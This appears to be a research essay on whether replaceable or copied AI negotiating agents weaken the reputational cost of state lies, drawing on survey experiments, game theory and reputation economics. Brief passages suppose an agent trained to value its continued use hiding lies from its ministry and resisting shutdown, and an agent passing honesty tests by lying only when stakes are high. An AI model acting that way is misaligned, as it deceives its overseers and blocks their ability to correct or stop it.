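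In the first experiment, run in August 2014, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes with B, whether A had the same leader during those disputes, whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Participants then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

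Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at about 80% if it had done so before and 35% if it had backed down. When the leader had complete control, past conduct moved the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points, a little over half as much, if a new one had taken over. When the leader had very little control, past conduct moved the estimate by 35 points under a new leader and 16 points more under the same one.

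The second experiment, in February 2015, replaced A and B with Iran and the United States in a detailed scenario based on a war game from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. Keeping the same leader added 5 points when he had little influence and 11 when he had a lot. The paper puts the effect under a new leader at 38 points, which can't easily be right, because the average across new and unchanged leaders was only 34. The 38 may be the figure for an unchanged leader, in which case the effect under a new leader would be about 30. On either reading, most of Iran's reputation belonged to the country rather than to its leader.

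Renshon and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that reputation attaches to whoever influences the decision, because observers want to predict what will happen next and the decision-maker's record is the best guide. If this is right, it supports the view that the state carries the reputation, at least when the agent only delivers what the ministry has decided. Such an agent has no influence over policy, so the upstream government learns nothing from its departure. The theory counts against the view if the ministry lets the agent choose its own threats, because the agent is then a decision-maker and part of the record should leave with it.

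How much of a reputation leaves with a leader also depends on the successor. Renshon and colleagues note that if successive leaders had almost identical preferences, the part of a reputation that belongs to individual leaders should become small or vanish. Replacing an AI agent with one that has the same weights and nearly the same instructions would be an extreme case of this, but replacing it with an agent from a different company would not.

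These results are imperfect evidence about the dam, because the participants were members of the American public, not officials, and the scenarios gave them the relevant history in a few plain sentences. The experiments also measured reputations for resolve, and the researchers never asked participants whether they would believe the country's next statement. Some reputation probably survives a change of leader, but the exact share is much less certain, and for honesty it could be higher or lower.

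Records of real disputes suggest that a change of leader matters more than the surveys imply. In *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, Wu and Wolford (2018) found that when two sides expected further disputes, the chance that a militarised dispute would escalate to force was high after a new leader took office and then declined. They found the same pattern after a change in a country's political institutions. One explanation is that observers are unsure about new leaders, so new leaders have a reason to establish a reputation early by fighting. They might also escalate for unrelated reasons, such as inexperience.

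The type of succession seems to matter too. *Same as the Old Boss*, a study of strategic rivals between 1918 and 2007, starts from the idea that new leaders have private reasons to bluff about their resolve. It predicts the greatest danger from democratic leaders with no ties to their predecessor's supporters and from autocrats who inherit their predecessor's supporters. The study found that only some kinds of turnover raised the risk of escalation. A defender of the state's reputation can accept both findings, because a new version of an AI agent changes neither the leader nor the constitution, and the government that might order the strike on the dam stays the same.

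Danielle Lupton concluded in *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* that leaders earn reputations mainly through their own statements and behaviour, even after controlling for characteristics of the state, and that these reputations resist change once formed. *How Leader-Specific Reputations Form and Change across Repeated Interactions*, a chapter in her later book, describes a survey experiment in which participants' early impressions of a leader strongly predicted their later ones. Another chapter, *How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, reports an experiment on what a new leader inherits. Of the background factors tested, only the state's existing reputation and its interest in the disputed issue consistently affected how participants judged the new leader. Jennifer Spindel, reviewing the book in RJISSF's *Roundtable 14 12*, took its overall lesson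 to be that leaders and states have independent reputations.

Lupton's findings conflict less with those of Renshon and colleagues than they first appear to. Participants in the A and B experiment knew only that the leader was new, so they relied on the country's record. Lupton's participants watched a leader speak and act, and they relied on what they saw. Together, the results suggest that a new leader starts with the state's record and gradually acquires his own. If people treat AI agents similarly, the downstream state's replacement agent would begin under suspicion, and its own conduct would count for more as the talks went on. But leaders decide policy as well as announce it, and nobody has run these experiments on agents that only speak.

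Governments notice when a rival tries to shed its past. In 1956, as Soviet leaders began to discredit Stalin, American officials asked whether the aim was to gain respectability abroad through "a complete break with the past". An upstream government might well ask the same about a new agent that replaced one caught lying a week earlier.

### Automated threats and harm done by machines

Research on machines and threats has mostly concerned weapons. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) ran survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. They compared nuclear threats backed by an automated launch system with threats that left the decision to people, and found that automation could make a threat more credible and respondents more willing to back down.

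Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents evidently did not dismiss a threat because a machine controlled the launch. But Schwartz and Horowitz attribute the extra credibility of automated threats to the loss of human control. A leader who has handed the launch decision to a machine can't easily change his mind, so the threat is less likely to be a bluff. An AI negotiator can announce that the air force will strike, but the government still decides whether the aircraft take off, and it can back down as easily as if an ambassador had made the threat. Automating the threat's delivery should therefore add no credibility. The study also didn't look at what happens to a state after an automated threat turns out to be false.

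Evidence on blame casts some doubt on the view that the state always bears the damage to its reputation. In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl (2022), people delegated a task that could harm others. The results suggest that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. If governments reacted in the same way, a state would lose less from its AI agent's lie than from its ambassador's. But this is one experiment with small stakes, and laboratory participants have little reason to look into how the machine came to do harm, while an upstream government facing a threat of war has strong reason to do so.

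### Blaming a malfunction

Suppose the downstream foreign minister tells the upstream government that nobody ordered the threat and that the agent made it up. Such a denial is the main difficulty for the claim that changing the agent makes no difference. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a malfunction would probably not free the state from responsibility, because an organ that disobeys its instructions still acts for the state. But honesty depends on what the speaker believed. If the ministry is telling the truth, it never lied, and the upstream government has learned nothing about whether the ministry's officials are honest.

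The excuse alone doesn't show whether the ministry lied, since a ministry that ordered the lie and one whose agent failed would both offer it. The upstream government has to judge by how common each case is. Suppose that in every hundred negotiations a ministry orders six false threats and its agent invents two more. The chance that the ministry ordered any given false threat is then 75%. If the agent invents eighteen instead of two, the chance falls to 25%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the excuse works better when such agents are known to be less reliable. A state that wanted to lie would therefore have some reason to use an agent with a reputation for making things up.

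The upstream government could disbelieve its neighbour after any false threat, whatever caused it. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) studied a similar problem in cartels, where each firm sees the market price but not how much the others are selling. A low price could mean that a firm has cheated or that demand has fallen. In their model, the firms start a price war either way, even though they can work out that nobody cheated, because cheating would be profitable if they made allowances for bad luck. Refusing excuses would likewise protect the neighbour's incentive to be honest, and it would also encourage the neighbour to test its agent properly. But honest states would sometimes lose their credibility because of a genuine fault, and their true warnings would be ignored.

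Companies have already tried to distance themselves from what their AI systems told people. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for wrong information its website chatbot had given a customer about refunds. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, it rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. That February, xAI had blamed an employee for a different unapproved change. Outsiders couldn't check who had ordered the changes, and xAI responded by publishing the instructions so that people could inspect later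 changes.

Neither case involved a state or a rival with much to lose, and the tribunal could order payment, whereas nobody can order the downstream government to pay. But governments were blaming accidents long before they had AI agents. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Washington first described it as a weather research aircraft whose pilot had reported trouble with his oxygen supply. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, alive. The State Department next claimed that nobody in Washington had authorised the flight, and Khrushchev said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower hadn't known about it. But Eisenhower took responsibility within days. If he had accepted that excuse, he would have been admitting that his subordinates could send spy planes over the Soviet Union without his knowledge.

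A suspicious adversary may also reject a true excuse. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said the Central Intelligence Agency had picked the wrong building because its maps were out of date. The United States apologised and paid compensation, and the agency dismissed an officer. Beijing called the explanation unconvincing.

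The U-2 case also shows why the malfunction excuse hurts the state even when the other side believes it. The downstream minister who says the agent invented the threat admits that the agent's other statements may be inventions too. The upstream government may no longer think the ministry dishonest, but it has no more reason than before to listen to the next warning, even a true one. In Sartori's terms, the state still loses future credibility, which is all that C measures. To regain it, the minister would have to persuade the upstream government that the fault lay in the old agent and that the new one doesn't share it.

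## The case that replaceable agents weaken the penalty for lying

A minister who plans to lie can benefit from replacing the agent even without proving that the old version malfunctioned. The upstream government only has to hesitate over how much of the old version's lie to hold against the new one. The ministry can foresee that hesitation, so it expects a smaller penalty before it tells the lie.

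The distrust that follows a lie restrains a state only if it continues after the state replaces the negotiator who lied. Governments can replace ambassadors too, but a recall is public, takes weeks and uses up one of a limited number of experienced people. A ministry could install a new version of an AI agent in an afternoon, and it would often have a routine reason for doing so. This would weaken the penalty for lying if other states distrusted the new version less than the old one, even if they knew it spoke for the same state.

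### How much bluffing a fresh start allows

Let r, the carry-over chance, be the probability that a lie exposed under one agent still counts against its replacement. If r is 1, the state bears the whole penalty whichever agent speaks for it, and if r is 0, each new agent starts with a clean record. Suppose the ministry always replaces an agent that the upstream government has caught bluffing, and that replacing it is free. A defender that bluffs then expects to lose rC if caught, whereas one with a permanent spokesman would lose C.

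Sartori's article has no such term, so the figures below are an approximation, not her results. They replace C with rC in her example, where war costs each side .1, the sides are evenly matched and C is about .025. They also hold C itself at that size, which matters a good deal. The formulas for l and m are otherwise unchanged. The share of challengers that a threat deters must be recalculated, because challengers allow for the increase in bluffing. If a fraction b of threats are bluffs, a challenger that values the issue at c expects bc + (1 − b)(.5c − .1) from attacking, so it stays out when c is below .2(1 − b)/(1 + b). With a permanent spokesman, a threat deters 18% of challengers, compared with 19% in Sartori's rounded figures.

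| Carry-over chance r | Expected loss if caught | Defenders bluff at values between | Bluffs as a share of threats | Challengers that a threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .025 | .11 and .15 | 4.5% | 18% |
| .75 | .019 | .09 and .16 | 8% | 17% |
| .5 | .0125 | .07 and .175 | 12% | 16% |
| .25 | .006 | .04 and .19 | 16% | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 and .20 | 20% | 13% |

A defender that values the issue at .09 concedes if it has a permanent spokesman, because a bluff would gain it .18 × .09, or about .016, against an expected loss of about .020. With an even chance of a clean start it bluffs, because the gain is about .014 and the expected loss only about .0105. When a clean start is certain (r = 0), every defender threatens, so the challenger learns nothing from a threat. The 13% of challengers that stay out are the same ones that would stay out if they ignored the defender altogether.

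One good effect of the lower penalty is that defenders with values between .15 and .175, who used to carry out their threats only to protect their credibility, back down at r = .5.

The value of r is hard to predict. In survey experiments by Renshon and colleagues, about 55% to 70% of the effect of a country's past conduct survived a change of leader. This is only a loose guide, because the experiments concerned resolve rather than honesty, and a new leader is a bigger change than a new spokesman. Still, the results suggest that a middling r is a reasonable concern.

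The table also overstates the penalty because it treats C as fixed, when credibility is valuable only if threats are mostly true. In the original example, being believed gains a defender about .015 per dispute. If 12% of threats are bluffs, that gain falls to about .007. Two disputes of disbelief then reduce a defender's payoff by about .012 instead of .025, and half of that is .006. At that penalty defenders bluff more, which further lowers the value of being believed, and the penalty keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. On these numbers, this happens at any carry-over chance below about .97, because two disputes of disbelief were only just enough to deter bluffing to begin with.

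The upstream government could make up for this by disbelieving the downstream state for longer. If nobody bluffs, being believed is worth about .02 per dispute, and five disputes without it add up to a loss of about .074 in present value. If a change of agent gives the downstream state an even chance of escaping punishment, its expected loss is .037, slightly more than the .033 needed to stop bluffing. Five springs of disbelief could therefore still keep it honest where two could not, but it would also be disbelieved for five springs after an honest error.

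### Cheap identities

Economists met a similar problem when people began to trade and talk online under names they could change in seconds. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large population whose members are paired at random in each round. If both players cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done before, but any player can take a new name for free and then looks the same as a real newcomer.

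When players can't change their names, they can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the last round. This doesn't work if changing names is free, because a cheater can take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Cooperation can still survive, but newcomers have to accept what Friedman and Resnick call dues. Veterans cheat them at first, often enough that nobody gains by misbehaving and starting again, and newcomers put up with it because they will be veterans later. One of their real examples is online trading of playing cards, where the trader without an established reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

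Dues are wasteful, since most newcomers have done nothing wrong. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about .95, against 1 with permanent names. Friedman and Resnick considered a rule under which veterans distrust newcomers only when some veteran cheated in the previous round. Nothing is lost under this rule as long as nobody errs, but in a large population somebody cheats by mistake nearly every round. They proved that, once players make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than imposing dues on every newcomer. AI agents also make mistakes, so an upstream government couldn't count on a rule that works only when nobody errs.

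The comparison with diplomacy has a weakness. Nobody at the dam talks is anonymous, and the upstream government knows that the new version speaks for the same neighbour, which is a good reason to think r is well above zero.

But an AI agent might work like a pseudonym even if everyone knows who is behind it. *How online misinformation works* (2025) notes that people with a lasting pseudonym have a reason to protect its reputation on the platform where it is known, but the falsehoods they spread under it needn't damage their reputation in real life. A ministry could try to create the same separation by giving its agent a name, a published record and a reputation of its own. A lie at the dam talks could then damage the agent's credibility there, but it would do less harm to the ministry's credibility on trade or borders. An upstream government used to judging the agent by the agent's own record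 would find it harder to blame the ministry for the agent's lies.

### When starting again is a punishment

A liar benefits from starting again under a new identity only if it loses little by doing so. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this for AI agents that sell services in online markets, where an agent's owner can abandon its identity and register another. Each agent in the model has a reputation score and a measure of how much evidence supports that score, and both bring in business. In each round, the agent can serve its clients honestly for a fee, or take a share of what they entrusted to it and restart from a lower position. Restarting carries a direct cost and usually a long period of rebuilding. A good reputation restrains the agent only if those losses outweigh what it can take.

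A better reputation can make cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more to an agent they trust. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case where reputations change very slowly and agents post no deposit, the temptation grows with reputation if the share an agent can take exceeds the total value of the fees it would otherwise earn on the same business. In their main numerical example, the share is .7 and the fee is .06 per round. If an agent values each round's income at nine-tenths of the previous round's, its future fees are worth .6, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. At nineteen-twentieths, the fees are worth 1.2, so a better reputation restrains cheating.

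A ministry might have its negotiating agent tell the truth about small matters for years, use the trust this earns to tell one large lie, and then retire the agent. A government could do the same with a respected ambassador, but it would lose the ambassador. A ministry that retires an agent still has the staff, tools and developer that produced it.

Gatta and colleagues also compared an agent that keeps its damaged identity after cheating with one that has to restart from almost nothing. In their simulations the forced restart generally deterred more cheating, because the agent that kept its identity also kept part of its record. So replacing a caught agent doesn't always avoid the penalty. If the upstream government gave every new version almost no trust, the downstream ministry might prefer to keep the old agent despite its damaged record. Replacement weakens the penalty when the new version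 inherits the state's ordinary standing but not the record of the lie.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), a design for a system in which researchers review each other's work, requires each new identity to go through probation. During that time it can stake only limited amounts and can't vouch for others, so that a new identity is worth less than a damaged one. An established member or an institution must also vouch for each newcomer. A member who does so puts up some of their own reputation and loses it if the newcomer cheats during a set period. In diplomacy, a third government might vouch for the new agent at the dam talks, but few governments would risk their own credibility on software that they neither trained nor control.

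Some markets require agents to post deposits, which the operator confiscates if they cheat. Under Gatta and colleagues' formula, the deposit in their main example would have to be about 60% of the value an agent handles to remove the immediate profit from cheating, ignoring future business. Deposits also burden honest agents, who could earn a return on the money elsewhere and who put less effort into their work as a result. Between states, the harder problem is deciding whether to confiscate the money. A market operator can see that an agent took a client's funds, but a neutral body could not easily establish whether the downstream air force had orders to strike the dam. A state prepared to risk a war over water is also unlikely to be deterred by a deposit.

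### What takes the place of losing office

Theories about political leaders seem at first to contradict the argument that a fresh start weakens the penalty for lying. In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) modeled diplomacy in which other states believe a government's statements only while its record of honesty is intact, and compared records that belong to the country with records that belong to the leader. If the record belongs to the leader, a country can recover its credibility by changing leaders, yet diplomacy can still work very well. Citizens want their country to be believed abroad, so they have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, and a leader who expects this avoids bluffing. Guisinger and Smith concluded that diplomacy works best when leaders are answerable at home.

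McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, developed the same idea for cooperation in general. They open with President Clinton's statement, at the start of NATO's air war in March 1999, that "We have no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia", which implied that relations could improve once the Yugoslav leadership had gone. An agent-specific punishment is aimed at a leader and ends when that leader leaves. This gives the people who can remove the leader a reason to do so, which in turn gives the leader a reason to keep agreements.

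In these theories the country escapes the penalty, but the leader who decided to lie does not. The prospect of losing office deters the leader from lying, as the prospect of losing credibility deters the state in Sartori's model. When an AI agent is replaced, the upstream government might restore its trust, just as McGillivray and Smith's states do when a leader falls, but the officials who ordered the lie remain in office. The retired version, at least if it was following instructions, made no choice that the prospect of retirement could have influenced.

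Renshon and colleagues point out that if a reputation belongs to the leader, a country can erase a bad one by replacing her, which gives it less reason to protect its reputation in the first place. This problem is greater with AI agents. Citizens have to go through something like an election or a coup to replace a leader, but a ministry could change its model after perhaps some weeks of testing.

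Something else would therefore have to replace loss of office as the penalty, and it could fall on the official who approved the agent's standing instructions. The downstream ministry could publish that official's name when it sent the agent to the talks, and the upstream government could refuse to deal with any later agent the same person had approved. This would restore something close to agent-specific punishment, applied to a human official. It would depend on the ministry naming the right person, and it would do little if the order to lie came from the head of government.

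An exposed lie can also hurt the company that trained the model. If the company sells to many governments, a lie by one customer's agent could make its other customers' agents less believable, so it might build models that refuse to lie or cut off customers that make them lie. That restraint disappears if the ministry trained the model itself or downloaded one whose weights anyone can use. Even when a company supplied the model, the ministry's instructions may have caused the lie, and the company will blame the ministry.

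A state could also try to give the agent its own stake by training it to value its continued use. If the agent decided for itself whether to bluff, it might then be careful. But it would also have a reason to hide its lies from the ministry and resist being switched off, and few governments would want a negotiator like that.

### Distrusting every new version

The upstream government can respond by treating every new version of the agent as unproven, whatever the reason for the change, and believing it only after it has told the truth for a while. A ministry then gains nothing by replacing an agent just because it was caught lying.

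The rule also hurts honest states. Ministries update their agents to fix faults, close security holes and replace models whose developers have withdrawn them. If each update puts a truthful state back on probation, other states will sometimes disbelieve its real warnings even though it has done nothing wrong. The downstream state's agent might truthfully warn that the air force has orders to strike, and the upstream government might start filling the dam anyway because the agent is only three weeks old.

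The rule also deters less than it seems to, because a penalty restrains a liar only by making the liar worse off than an honest state. Suppose the downstream ministry updates its agent every four months and the upstream government disbelieves each version for its first two. A version caught lying just after its probation ends costs the ministry two months of credibility. A version caught on the day before an update costs it nothing, because the next version would have gone on probation anyway. Whoever controls the schedule can save the lie for the last day. (Whether models themselves deceive more as a deadline nears is a separate question, and one for experiments.)

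How serious this is depends on how often models are updated. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, Sonnet 4 in May and Sonnet 4.5 in September, which is a new version every three or four months. The US State Department's StateChat can have run on Sonnet 4.5 for about five months at most, from the model's release until the department switched away from it in early March 2026, while a diplomat's posting lasts two or three years. Two governments that negotiate a filling schedule every spring would rarely deal with the same version twice.

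Trust builds slowly. To be 95% confident that an agent lies in fewer than one in twenty of its statements, a listener must check 59 statements and find them all true, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If the upstream government could check ten of the agent's claims a month, this would take about six months, longer than the gap between releases. This calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to lie about trivial matters as important ones, but a competent liar would lie more often about important ones.

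Disbelieving a caught state for longer also stops working as a remedy if the state replaces its agent often. Suppose the downstream ministry changes its agent every spring, and each change gives it an even chance of escaping the rest of its punishment. Disbelief then lasts into the first spring with probability .5, into the second with probability .25, and so on. Even if the upstream government meant to disbelieve its neighbour for ever, the expected loss would be only about .016, half of the .033 needed to stop bluffing. With yearly replacement, no length of disbelief would be enough unless its chance of surviving each change was about .7 or more.

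A ministry could keep one version of its agent for years, especially if it held its own copy of the weights, and a state that wanted others to believe it would have a reason to do so. But even an unchanged version can vary in its behavior. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, point out that language models choose their words partly by chance and respond differently to small changes in wording. Over a series of simulated exchanges, their agents' descriptions of themselves drifted steadily from where they had started. They define an agent's identity as whichever attributes stay nearly constant over a chosen period. By that definition, two versions could be the same agent for one purpose and different agents for another. The upstream government cares mainly about whether the agent asserts things it has reason to think false, and an update that improves the agent's French might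 leave that unchanged.

### Expiry dates for evidence

Engineers who design markets for AI agents face the same problem with competence. Mittal's *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes how an agent's provider can swap the model behind it without changing its advertisement, so a reliable service can get worse overnight without customers being told. Mittal proposes that agents publish evidence of their reliability with a version number and an expiry date, such as an accuracy figure from a named test that is valid for thirty days. Changing the model would immediately cancel the earlier evidence, and the agent would have to prove its reliability again. Customers could also test agents with tasks whose answers they already know.

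If two governments copied this rule unchanged, it would favour liars, because a change of model would cancel all earlier evidence, including evidence of an exposed lie. Mittal relies on the new tests to catch a bad replacement. This is sensible for competence, since an agent that can't summarise a contract can't easily pretend that it can. But an agent that lies only when a lie is valuable can pass any number of honesty tests by telling the truth about things that don't matter. The upstream negotiators could ask the new version about matters they had already checked, but they would learn only that it tells the truth when it might be under test.

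Another approach gives the agent an identity meant to survive a change of model. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, describe an identity contract, a versioned file that lists an agent's name, commitments, values and predecessors, and sets rules on who may change it. They gave such files to agents running on three OpenAI models. When asked directly, the agents named their immediate predecessor in all 48 cases, but they mentioned it in only one of 48 when describing themselves and their origins in their own words. An upstream negotiator who wanted to know about an earlier version would have to ask. Zhao and Zhao did not change the model underneath a working agent, so it is still an open question whether commitments in a file would survive the change. In diplomacy, the downstream ministry would write the file and could leave out the version that lied.

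Friedman and Resnick proposed giving people names they could not replace. A trusted intermediary would give each person a single identifier for each area of activity, and anyone who turned up without one would arouse suspicion. States already have something like this. If the downstream government declared that all its agents at the dam talks, past and future, spoke under one name with one record, it would be promising that earlier agents' lies would stay on the record of later ones. The upstream government could remind it of that promise, but would still have to decide for itself how strongly an old lie counts as evidence about a new version.

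A state dealing with another ministry's agents could also treat truthful statements and lies differently when an agent is updated. A version's truthful record would expire with that version, while an exposed lie would keep counting against the ministry. There is some logic in this, because years of true statements partly reflect how that version behaved, whereas a lie the ministry ordered reflects the ministry, which has not been replaced. The rule would remove the advantage of replacing a caught agent or lying just before an update. But it would also discourage honest states from updating, because a ministry with a good record might keep an old agent that sometimes invents things rather than switch to a more accurate one that would have to start without that record.

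## The case that copied agents could earn firmer reputations than diplomats

A ministry can run many copies of the same version of an agent at once, and in a week the copies may say more to foreign governments than an ambassador says in a whole posting. Although frequent replacement leaves those governments little time to judge each version, one that talks that much could build a substantial record before the ministry replaces it. A lie by any one copy would also be evidence about all of them.

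### How quickly copies build a record

Suppose that 5% of an agent's statements are lies and that other governments expose one lie in ten. Each statement has a 0.5% chance of being an exposed lie, so the chance of at least one exposure after n statements is 1 − 0.995^n. A single envoy might make 20 statements in a short round of talks, which gives a 9.5% chance of exposure. Fifty copies making 20 statements each would make 1,000 in total, which raises the chance to over 99%.

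A truthful version would also earn trust faster. Checking ten statements a month, the upstream government alone would need about six months to verify the 59 that justify confidence in a new version. Fifty governments checking at the same rate and sharing their results would need about four days. Other states could then put every new version on probation to guard against ministries that retire agents caught lying, with little burden on honest states.

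Fifty ambassadors could also make 1,000 statements, but they are less alike than copies, so a lie one of them tells on his own initiative is weak evidence about the other forty-nine.

This depends on governments sharing what they learn, and they often have reasons not to. The upstream government learned from an intercepted message that the strike orders didn't exist, and it may not want its neighbour to know it can read such messages. If it accuses the downstream agent without showing proof, a third government hears only an accusation from an interested party.

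The arithmetic also depends on the agent lying at a steady rate. A ministry that has its agent lie once, at the dam talks, faces the same 10% chance of exposure whether its other copies make twenty true statements or twenty thousand. A large record therefore helps much more in catching habitual liars than in catching a ministry that saves its lies for the issues it cares about most.

### Lying in every room at once

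Copying might still restrain the occasional liar by making exposure more damaging. In Sartori's example, a defender loses about .025 when its bluff is exposed, and bluffing stops altogether when that loss reaches about .033. If the ministry lost a third more from an exposed bluff over the dam because its trade and border talks also suffered, bluffing would no longer be worthwhile.

Economists have studied the same question for firms. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examines whether rivals that meet in several markets find it easier to keep prices high. When the markets are identical, the extra contact adds no restraint. A firm that expects undercutting in one market to start a price war in all of them has no reason to cheat in only one, so if it cheats, it will do so in every market on the same day. With n markets, it gains n times as much and loses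 n times as much, which leaves the same balance as in a single market. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, notes that Bernheim and Whinston called this an "irrelevance result".

A ministry with fifty copies could likewise have all fifty lie on the same morning by editing their standing instructions once. Getting fifty ambassadors to do the same would be harder, because each would need orders and some might object or leak them.

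The irrelevance result assumes that the markets are alike and that everyone can see what happens in them. When the markets differ, linking them can help. In an example from Thomas, two firms can keep prices high in one market if they value the next period at least half as much as the present one. In a second market, where the future counts for less, as it would if the firms met there only every other period, the requirement rises to about .707. If the firms link the two markets, they need only about .618 to keep prices high in both, because the first market has more deterrence than it needs and the excess helps keep prices high in the second.

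Suppose the two river states negotiate over fishing every six months and over the dam once a year, and the downstream state values each half-year at .65 of the one before. If its gains from lying followed the same pattern, the dam talks alone would not keep it honest, but the fear of also losing its credibility over fishing could.

Temptation also varies over time. Li and Powell (2018), in *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations*, show that this gives breadth some value even when all the dealings are of the same kind, because cooperation then depends on something close to the average temptation instead of the worst one. Suppose that being believed in future is worth 4 to the ministry in each set of talks, and that a lie gains it 8 in one spring out of five and 1 in the others. In a single set of talks, the ministry lies whenever the gain is 8. With twenty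 sets of talks it has 80 to lose, and lying in all of them gains more than 80 only if at least nine offer a gain of 8 in the same spring, which happens about once in a hundred springs. In Li and Powell's scheme, the parties stop cooperating in those rare periods and resume afterwards.

Li and Powell assume that both sides can see how large the temptation is, and that temptations in different dealings rise and fall independently. Neither assumption fits the dam well. The upstream government can't see how much the downstream government cares about the dam, and a government close to war may want to mislead its neighbour, its allies and its grain suppliers in the same week.

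*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* identifies another exception, which may suit states better. Contact across markets always makes cooperation easier if each further loss hurts more than the last. A government that one neighbour disbelieves can still turn to others for mediation or support, but one that nobody believes can't, so the last losses of credibility may well hurt the most.

In these models, the same rivals meet in several places. If the fifty copies are talking to fifty different governments, each government would have to punish a lie told to another, perhaps harming its own talks.

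### Telling lies from errors

AI agents also say false things by mistake, and a ministry caught lying can blame a malfunction. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel model can't tell cheating from bad luck either, so they punish both. Matsushima showed in *Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion* (1998, journal version 2001) that firms in a single market can't avoid some loss from this, even in a long relationship. Firms that meet in enough markets can come close to the best outcome, and they need to be only slightly more patient than firms that see each other's conduct perfectly. Luck averages out over many markets, so a firm can compare the number of bad results with the number that chance alone would produce.

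Many copies would let governments do the same with false statements. Suppose that an honest ministry's agent invents 2% of what it says, that lying raises a dishonest ministry's share of false statements to 5%, and that other governments expose one false statement in ten. They then agree to treat a ministry as a liar if they expose more than a set number of its false statements.

| Statements | Expected exposures, honest ministry | Expected exposures, dishonest ministry | Number that counts as lying | Chance of condemning the honest ministry | Chance of catching the dishonest one |
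|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 5 or more | 5% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 50 | 35 or more | 0.15% | 99% |

A single ambassador would take many years to make 10,000 checkable statements, but a few hundred copies of an agent might do it in a few months. This is the best argument for copying, because a long record makes it harder for a state to blame its lies on a malfunction. A state can easily pass off one invented threat as a fault, but not fifty exposed falsehoods in 10,000 statements from a model that normally produces twenty. Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), in *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, show that the total loss from undeserved punishment need not grow with the number of markets. In their model of two firms, the total equals the loss in the one market where cheating is most tempting, so the loss per market shrinks as the firms add more markets.

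Much depends on how governments link the talks, however. Counting a lie exposed in one negotiation against a government in all of them works poorly when agents make mistakes. Thomas illustrates this with two markets, each of which has a one-in-four chance of a bad result through no fault of either firm. Cooperation breaks down in both markets one time in sixteen if the firms treat them separately, but seven times in sixteen if a bad result in either ends cooperation in both. Under this rule, a ministry with fifty copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance per season of an innocent mistake that someone exposes, would have about a 39% chance each season of losing its credibility everywhere.

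A more careful rule forgives isolated failures and reserves heavy punishment for failures in several places at once. Thomas shows that if failures are rare, a firm can cheat in one market under this rule, rely on the others to look normal, and plead bad luck. Linking therefore helps only where chance already produces a fair number of failures. A ministry that lies only over the dam is much like this firm. Its one exposed lie would raise the total from 20 to 21, too small an increase to be informative. The upstream government would have to look at what the lie was about, and would then be judging a single statement again.

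### Names that outlive their users

People usually track a long record under a name, which can last much longer than anyone who uses it. David Kreps, in *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990), asked why a customer should trust a seller who will soon leave the business and so has no future dealings to lose. In his model the seller buys the firm's name when he starts and sells it when he leaves, recovering his money only if he hasn't abused his customers' trust. If abuse would gain him 3 but lose him a resale worth 5, he deals honestly even in his last week.

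Like one of Kreps's sellers, a version of an AI agent has a short career, but it neither buys its name nor sells it to its successor. The name's owner is the one with a stake in its reputation. If the ministry owns the name, it loses when it has the agent lie, and the theory is consistent with the view that the state carries the reputation whoever speaks for it.

The incentive to be honest is weaker if the name belongs to a developer whose model serves several states. Suppose five states use one model, and an exposed lie by any of them lowers the future credibility of each by .01. A state that can gain .02 by lying will lie even if it is certain to be caught, although the five together lose .05. Each state is tempted to lie too often because the others bear most of the damage, much as each boat in a shared fishery is tempted to take too many fish. A truthful warning from one of the other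 four might then fail because the downstream ministry's agent lied about its air force.

The developer has a reason to stop customers from using its agents to lie. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, found that the price of a firm's name rises after a success and falls after a failure, so a developer whose customers lie could expect to charge less. But the developer may not see a customer's instructions, and a government running the model on its own computers would probably not want to share them.

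Hearers could limit the damage by comparing the five states. If four have used the same model for years without being caught in a lie, the fifth state's lie probably came from its instructions rather than the model. Sharing a model would then make it easier to blame the right government. The comparison is less useful if all five began using the model recently, or if hearers don't know which model each state uses.

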